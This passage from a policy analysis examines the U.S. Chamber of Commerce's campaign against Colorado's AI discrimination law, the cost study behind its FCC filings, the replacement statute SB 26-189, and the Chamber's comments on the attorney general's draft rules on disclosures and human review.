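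SB 24-205 had little to do with any of this, because software that reroutes internet traffic does not make consequential decisions. A broadband company would have had duties under the act when it screened job applicants, like any other employer. Crenshaw relied on section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state requirements that prevent a company from providing telecommunications service, but he did not explain how a rule on hiring or lending would do that. He also did not propose that the FCC adopt its own rules on such decisions, so preemption would have removed Colorado's protections without replacing them.

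Attorneys general from states including Utah and Washington told the FCC that it had no authority to preempt state AI laws, according to JD Supra's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*. In their reply to the Chamber and other commenters, which the California Attorney General published, they noted that businesses use AI for purposes ranging from product rankings to health care diagnostics. EPIC (2026) and two other advocacy groups also argued that Congress had never given the agency this power.

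### The Common Sense Institute's cost estimate

In both FCC filings, Crenshaw wrote that the Colorado law would cost the state $5.5 billion in GDP in 2030 through its effects on development, and $7 billion in economic output through its effects on deployers. The figures come from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study for the Common Sense Institute, a research group that calls itself nonpartisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise." Business and community leaders founded the institute. Its self-description in the study does not name its funders.

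Young and colleagues used a commercial model of the state economy from Regional Economic Models, Inc. (REMI). The model estimates how a change in costs or investment, entered by the user, would affect jobs and output. The results therefore depend heavily on the size of that change, which Young and colleagues mostly assumed.

| Assumed effect of the law | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
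| Growth in venture investment is 17% lower | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture investment is 39.6% lower | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector adds about 40% less to GDP growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Spending on human resources technology rises 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Production costs rise 1% in six sectors | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

For developers, Young and colleagues started from research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. That research found that after the law took effect, venture deals fell by at least 17% and the amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. They expected Colorado's venture investment to grow by about $292 million in 2026, so a 17% reduction in that growth came to about $50 million, the smallest estimate in the table.

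The study reached $5.5 billion by applying the roughly 40% reduction to the technology sector's whole contribution to the state's growth. This step is the weakest part of the study, which gives no evidence that a drop in venture funding slows an entire industry by the same percentage. It made the estimated loss about 38 times as large and produced the GDP figure that Crenshaw gave the FCC.

For deployers, they assumed that production costs would rise by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They called this "highly conservative", explaining that data were scarce and they wanted to show the harm even a small burden could do. But 1% of all production costs is not obviously small, because a hospital's costs include wages, drugs and buildings, while the act's duties applied only to software that helps make certain decisions. Health care alone accounted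 for over 13,300 of the projected job losses.

The human resources estimate is closer to a compliance cost, because it starts from what companies spend on the relevant technology. But the 10% increase came from research on how many work tasks language models could affect, not from an estimate of what compliance would cost. The study also left out most effects on consumers, so it cannot show whether the law's costs would have exceeded its benefits.

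Impact assessments take staff time and legal advice, so the law would have cost something, but the study does not establish how much. Crenshaw presented the study's scenarios to the FCC as effects the law "will cause." He also paired a GDP figure with an output figure, which is larger because it includes what businesses buy from one another. The matching GDP figure for deployers was just over $4 billion.

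In their November article, Crenshaw and Richards overstated the study further, writing that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado. They calculated that the same decline nationwide could cost up to 713,000 jobs. Young and colleagues had not projected this decline. They had taken the 1% figure from a study of Florida, noted that it was only an assumption, and tested what would happen if it applied to Colorado. A second national estimate, of 92,000 lost jobs, was based on the assumption that small businesses' investment in AI would slow by 0.17%.

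The article's survey figures are more relevant. A third of small businesses said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with regulations like Colorado's and California's. Like the Chamber's earlier surveys, this result shows that owners expected a burden, but not how many of them used AI in ways the Colorado law covered.

### Federal pressure and the xAI suit

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Crenshaw praised the order in a statement that day and asked Congress to make a national policy permanent (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the Chamber still needed Congress to act.

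xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged SB 24-205 in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department intervened on its side in April 2026. Weiser agreed that month to suspend enforcement. Because nobody else could enforce the act, its June 30 start date lost most of its practical meaning. The court stayed enforcement because lawmakers were likely to replace the law, not because it had found the law unconstitutional, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

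By then a draft replacement already existed. Polis had convened a working group in October 2025 on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group, which included technology companies, hospitals, school districts and consumer advocates, released its draft in March 2026. The Justice Department's intervention therefore cannot explain most of the new law's contents, though the suit made it riskier to leave the old law in place.

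### What SB 26-189 changed

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's pending suit could delay it.

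The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the term *high-risk AI system* with *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT). ADMT is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, to help make a decision about someone. It includes conventional scoring software as well as AI. The law applies if the output *materially influences* a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome.

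| Provision | In SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | Kept |
| Correction of data and human review after an adverse decision | Kept |
| Enforcement only by the attorney general | Kept |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Risk management programs and impact assessments | Dropped |
| Duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | Dropped |
| Coverage of legal services | Dropped |
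| Division of fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases | Added |
| 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 | Added |

The Denver company that ranks résumés no longer has to assess its tool for bias. It must post a notice that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, describe the ranking's role in the decision. If the applicant asks, the company must name the tool and its developer and list the types and sources of personal data used. The applicant can correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable." The vendor must tell the company what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and what its limits are.

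The sponsors argued that people turned down by automated technology deserve to know what criteria went into the decision, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. But the new law requires a deployer only to describe an adverse decision and the technology's role in it, while the 2024 act required the deployer to state the main reasons for the decision.

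The law largely favors business on liability, the issue that broke the August deal. Developers and deployers can both be liable under existing discrimination law, according to their relative fault. The act creates no new joint and several liability. A developer is not liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended or marketed. But neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

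SB 26-189 is much closer to the Chamber's gap-filling approach than the law it replaced. It relies on existing law to punish discrimination and adds disclosures that help people learn when they may have a claim. Lenders can meet the notice rules with the notices federal credit law already requires, if those contain the necessary information. The act has no exemption for small deployers, but the 2024 exemption mainly covered risk programs and assessments that are no longer required.

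Consumer advocates in the working group accepted the compromise. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative testified for the bill on May 5 and warned lawmakers that changing it could upset an agreement in which every side had made concessions. Rodriguez was less satisfied with his own bill, according to Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). He blamed the technology industry's spending and the Trump administration's opposition to state rules for a result "whittled down to no testing." The lack of testing is the main loss. A rejected applicant may now learn that a ranking counted against them, but nobody has to check whether the tool ranks older applicants lower as a group.

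In a proposed policy statement in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, wrote that the new version of the law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one and that federal law might preempt it. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC argued that the liability provisions pressure developers to alter their systems' outputs in ways that could break federal law.

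The provisions name developers as possible defendants, which gives developers a reason to adjust a tool that produces unlawful results. But the ban on discrimination comes from other Colorado statutes, so the FTC is partly objecting to applying ordinary discrimination law to AI. Crenshaw and Richards had said states should keep enforcing those laws.

### The veto of HB26-1210

In the same session, the U.S. Chamber also opposed Colorado's House Bill 26-1210, which would have barred companies from using surveillance data, such as personal information collected from online activity, to set individual prices and pay. On May 11, Richards (2026) asked Polis to veto the bill. He argued that its broad definitions could cover loyalty discounts and other offers that help customers, and he objected to its private right to sue.

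Polis vetoed the bill on June 2. Like Richards, he called it too broad, and said it would punish lower prices as well as higher ones, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. EPIC replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill had exempted a long list of discounts.

Polis also called the bill redundant because of SB 26-189, but the two overlap very little. On pay, SB 26-189 requires disclosure but does not stop employers from using surveillance data to set wages. It covers prices only in fields such as housing, lending and insurance. One of the bill's sponsors had complained about the prices of groceries and plane tickets, which SB 26-189 does not cover.

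## Crenshaw's comments on the rules for the new Colorado law

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and lets him clarify the meaning of "materially influence", according to Holland & Knight (2026). Crenshaw filed comments for the Chamber on July 13, September 4 and October 26, 2026. The Colorado Department of Law ("the Department"), which the attorney general heads, granted his most important request, a narrower test for which uses of software the law covers. It kept most of the disclosure rules he opposed and did not postpone the start date.

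Crenshaw wrote the first letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026), before the Colorado Department of Law had drafted any rules. He warned that the law "could be interpreted more broadly than any ADMT law" in the country or the world. On August 11 the Department published a draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which also covers chatbots under a separate act. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the draft's rules one by one. The Department had promised a revised version by September 23 but dated its interim draft October 6. Crenshaw (2026) answered that draft on October 26, the day of the public hearing.

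Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and the children's advocacy group Fairplay had welcomed the rulemaking in July (EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, 2026). According to EPIC, its counsel Kara Williams testified at the October hearing that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

### When software "materially influences" a decision

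The law covers software whose output is a "non-de minimis factor" in a consequential decision and affects the decision's outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. It does not specify how to tell whether an employee relied on a score or merely saw it.

In July Crenshaw proposed that the law not apply if a person reviewed the output and exercised independent judgment, even if that person usually agreed with the software. The test would be whether the person had the authority to override the output, "not whether they routinely do so." An employer could meet much of this test on paper by authorizing a recruiter to override a ranking, even if the recruiter never did. Crenshaw also wanted to exclude tools that merely "inform" or "assist" a person, although the statute lists recommending as one way to affect an outcome.

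In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards and asked the public to choose:

- **Standard 1** treated an output as de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental." An output could count even if other factors mattered more.
- **Standard 2** treated an output as de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor." It could fall below that level if independent information played a "significantly larger role."

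Suppose a hiring manager bases a decision 20% on a résumé score and 80% on interviews. Standard 1 would cover the score because 20% is not trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews played a significantly larger role, so the law did not apply.

Crenshaw supported Standard 2 in September. So did SIFMA (2026), the trade group for securities firms, which wanted to strengthen it. The Department adopted it in the interim draft. The standard gives businesses credit for real human judgment, but it is a strained reading of the statute. "De minimis" ordinarily means trivial, and a factor can be well above trivial without being substantial. Crenshaw repeatedly complained that the Department was going beyond the statutory text, but he supported a definition that appears to cover less than the text does.

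Under both standards, the Department would also presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and it was consistent with the outcome. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence.

Suppose a loan officer sees that software has scored an applicant 38 out of 100 and recommended denial. The officer then reads the applicant's bank statements and pay records, finds that debt payments already take up most of the applicant's income, and denies the loan. The presumption applies because the score concerned this applicant, the officer saw it, and the decision matched it.

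Under Standard 1, the lender could have struggled to rebut it. One clear way would have been to show that the officer had recorded a judgment before seeing the score, but this officer saw the score first. The lender would have needed other persuasive evidence that the officer's judgment was independent.

Under Standard 2, the lender could show that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the denial, and that the officer had the authority and knowledge to decide. The financial records and the officer's notes would probably be enough evidence. If the officer had glanced at the file for 30 seconds and written nothing down, the lender would probably fail to meet the standard, and the applicant would be entitled to the law's disclosures and human review.

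In October, Crenshaw welcomed the choice of Standard 2 and the interim draft's broader list of rebuttal evidence, but asked the Department to drop the trigger based on a matching outcome. He argued that this trigger "conflates correlation with causation" and penalizes accuracy, since a careful officer and accurate software will often agree. He is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption only determines who must produce evidence first, and the lender, unlike the applicant, has the officer's notes.

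Crenshaw's claim that the presumption removes the incentive for human review is weaker, because the lender would rebut the presumption with a documented independent review. The real burden is keeping that evidence for every decision, which could be considerable for a company that processes thousands of applications.

He also wanted the Department to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as software that rejects every applicant below a minimum credit score. The interim draft partly met this request by counting a consistently applied cut-off as evidence against material influence. In July and September, Crenshaw also asked for an exclusion for tools that summarize, translate or organize information. This was largely unnecessary because the statute already excluded tools used solely for those purposes, and the Department had repeated this in both standards.

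### How broad the law is compared with California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared them with Colorado's law in *A view from DC*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | None; nonprofits are also covered | About $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or over half of revenue from selling or sharing data |
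| Role of the software | Makes, guides or assists a decision, and materially influences it | Substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Insurance and essential government services | Covered | Not covered |
| Notice before use | General notice, which can be a public posting | Detailed notice, including how to opt out |
| Choice or review | Human review after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |

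Crenshaw is largely right that Colorado's rules are broad, at least compared with California's. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) made the same point in July. A landlord with five employees that considers a tenant-screening score alongside other information could have duties in Colorado, but would probably be too small for California's rules to apply. Even a large landlord could avoid California's rules if an employee understood the score, analyzed it with other relevant information and had the authority to change the decision.

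The law firm ZwillGen noted that Colorado's law also protects applicants who live elsewhere if a company evaluates them for a job in Colorado. Connecticut's rules, which Crenshaw also cited, are narrower and cover only employment.

The worldwide claim is harder to support. Colorado's law is broader than Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in one way, because Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. But Colorado's law is also narrower, because it is limited to a list of fields such as housing and employment.

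Crenshaw was also comparing definitions, which do not determine how much a covered company must do. California requires a more detailed notice and either an opt-out or a human appeal. It makes an exception for some hiring and admissions tools that assess ability and do not unlawfully discriminate. California's rules could be more demanding for a large company that fully automates decisions outside that exception.

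Adopting Standard 2 also narrowed the difference between Colorado and California, because its emphasis on other information, subject knowledge and authority resembles California's test for human involvement. Crenshaw warned in July about how Colorado could interpret its law, and the interim draft made the broadest interpretation less likely.

### Reasons, data sources and scores

The statute requires a company to send a "plain language description" of an adverse decision and the software's role in it. The Colorado Department of Law went further in August by requiring the principal reasons "with specificity", along with any score used as a basis for the decision. In one of its examples, a landlord charges a tenant a larger security deposit because software predicted a high risk of property damage. The landlord would have to disclose the risk score of 82 out of 100 and explain that it came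 from the tenant's rental history and credit score.

Crenshaw objected in September that the statute does not require reasons or scores in this first notice. This is one of his strongest arguments, because the legislature had dropped the 2024 act's duty to give the main reasons and the draft restored it by rule. But the Department can point to its duty to "clarify and implement" the disclosure provisions, and a description of the software's role may mean little without reasons.

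The August draft also said that a company would violate the disclosure requirement if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision. Crenshaw called this an "explainability mandate" that would in effect prohibit some systems. The provision would probably discourage companies from making important decisions with systems they cannot explain. But this kind of obligation would not be new for lenders, because federal credit law already requires them to give specific reasons for a denial.

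The dispute over data sources concerns what a company must tell a rejected person who asks. The statute requires the company to disclose "the types, categories, and sources of personal data used." The August draft required it to name each source, including data brokers, courts, schools and employers. If a broker had obtained the data elsewhere, the company also had to name the original source.

Crenshaw asked in all three letters that companies be allowed to give categories such as "public records" instead of naming their sources. In October he argued that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. This misreads the phrase, in which "categories" refers to the data and "sources" to where it came from. For example, "criminal history" is a category of data, while a particular county court is a source. In September he had pointed out that Colorado's privacy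 law is built around categories, not sources. That comparison hurts his case, because lawmakers chose to include "sources" in the newer law.

Names also help people correct errors. A tenant whose file contains someone else's conviction needs to know which court or broker supplied the record to have it corrected at the source. Federal credit reporting law already requires companies to name the consumer reporting agency whose report they used. Crenshaw raised concerns about trade secrets, but the August draft let companies withhold trade secrets if they told the consumer they were doing so.

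His objection to tracing data back through several suppliers is stronger. Crenshaw wrote in his October letter that the interim draft presumed a deployer knew what sources its vendor used. A small employer that buys a hiring tool may have no way to find out. As a fallback, he suggested that companies name only their direct data source. Consumers could then start tracing the data from that source, and employers would not all have to investigate a data broker's suppliers.

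The statute gives people a right to correct wrong data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The August draft included the final score or ranking in the personal data that companies must give people on request. In September, Crenshaw asked the Department to state clearly that seeing a score does not create a right to change it, and the interim draft did so.

In October he went further and proposed that companies disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself. He argued that consumers could use scores to reverse-engineer a model or commit fraud. One applicant's score reveals little about a complex model, although someone who collected many scores and their inputs could learn more. California also gives consumers access to the specific output, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Crenshaw had urged Colorado to align its rules with California's, but this proposal would require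 companies to disclose less than California does.

Crenshaw's argument about timing was stronger. When third parties held the relevant data, the interim draft gave the company 15 days to list them all. He asked for 45 days, the period the rules already set for other responses.

### Human review

Crenshaw wrote that the statute's "meaningful human review" requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. According to the Colorado Department of Law, the definition also requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence, which means looking beyond the software's output.

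The August draft added conditions for the review. Whenever feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who did not make the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who did. ADMT could not assist in the review. The company had to keep records of the reviewer's training, the evidence and the reasons for the result, and normally had to finish the review within 45 days.

Crenshaw argued that small businesses would struggle to find an independent reviewer. A company with one hiring manager may have nobody suitable, but he did not mention the draft's words "whenever feasible." The draft also made a company's size and capacity a factor in whether review was commercially reasonable. These provisions resolve much of his objection, although the company would still have to prove that review was not reasonable.

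The ban on ADMT assistance was harder to defend. Crenshaw argued that reviewers should be able to use software to help them exercise their own judgment. The draft was also somewhat inconsistent, because it allowed a company to review some decisions by correcting a faulty system and rerunning the process. A reviewer could still have used software that only summarized or organized documents, since the statute excludes such tools from ADMT.

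Crenshaw also objected to a statement that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful." He feared that regulators would infer that a review confirming the original decision was not meaningful. The Department's example of a store credit card suggests otherwise, because the Department treats the review as sufficient when the reviewer checks that the software worked properly, finds that the applicant's credit score was too low and confirms the denial. Crenshaw asked the Department to say directly that a review confirming the original decision can be meaningful, which would have removed the doubt.

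The draft also required companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible." This could let a tenant stay in an apartment while the landlord checked whether an error had led to a refusal to renew the lease. Crenshaw replied that the requirement could delay hiring and other urgent decisions, and that repeated correction requests could extend the delay indefinitely. His proposed limit on repeat requests is sensible, but a blanket exception for urgent decisions could remove the protection when people need it most.

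In October, Crenshaw still thought the human-review rules were more prescriptive than the statute, so the Department had not fully accepted his request to simplify them.

### Overlap with federal credit law

Two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, already require notices of certain adverse decisions. Crenshaw asked the Department to treat compliance with these laws as compliance with Colorado's disclosure rules for credit decisions.

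The August draft, like the statute, already granted much of what Crenshaw requested. A lender's federal notice would be enough if it arrived within 30 days and included the information Colorado required on how to learn about the software and its data sources, correct errors and request human review. Crenshaw repeated his request in September without discussing this provision. Accepting the federal notice alone would have saved lenders some work, but a rejected borrower might never have learned about the new Colorado rights.

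Crenshaw found a likely mistake in one of the draft's examples. The example required a disclosure when a bank used ADMT to send a customer's credit card debt to collections, but the draft's definition of financial services did not clearly include debt collection. He also asked the Department to remove installment plans from that definition so that it would not cover ordinary payment plans for phones and other devices.

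### Time to comply and the pending lawsuit

The draft rules would take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the statute. In September Crenshaw asked for a grace period or a promise of lenient enforcement at first. According to Crenshaw, the Department responded in a cover letter to the interim draft that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

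He replied that this statement neither binds future enforcement nor defines those violations. This is a reasonable concern, particularly because Weiser's second term as attorney general ends in January 2027. In October Crenshaw asked that duties under the rules begin at least 12 months after the final rules are published. As alternatives, he suggested a grace period from enforcement or staggered deadlines for the most demanding duties.

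Other business groups also asked for more time at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The law firm Seyfarth gave their concerns some support in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), concluding that the proposed rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest.

However, the statute would still take effect on January 1 if the rules were delayed, so companies would have to provide notices, corrections and human review with less guidance. They have also known their basic duties since Polis signed the law in May. The case for extra time is strongest for details that appeared only in the draft rules, such as tracing data sources. The law also eases the transition by giving companies 60 days to fix violations, unless the violations are knowing or repeated.

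Crenshaw also criticized the Department for not publishing a quantitative analysis of compliance costs. One would have been useful, since neither side had offered much reliable evidence on costs. But anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication in the state's official register, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

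A search found no final rules as of December 5, 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, and no decision on an injunction in xAI's lawsuit. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, described the case as ongoing on June 1. According to HR Dive (2026), the April order suspending enforcement gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction or amend its complaint after Colorado adopted new legislation or rules. If Polis's signature on May 14 started that period, it ended on June 11.

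The order protects companies from penalties for alleged violations up to 14 days after a ruling on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. But the parties had asked the court to suspend enforcement of SB 24-205, not its replacement, SB 26-189, so it is unclear whether the order would protect a company that violates the new law in January.
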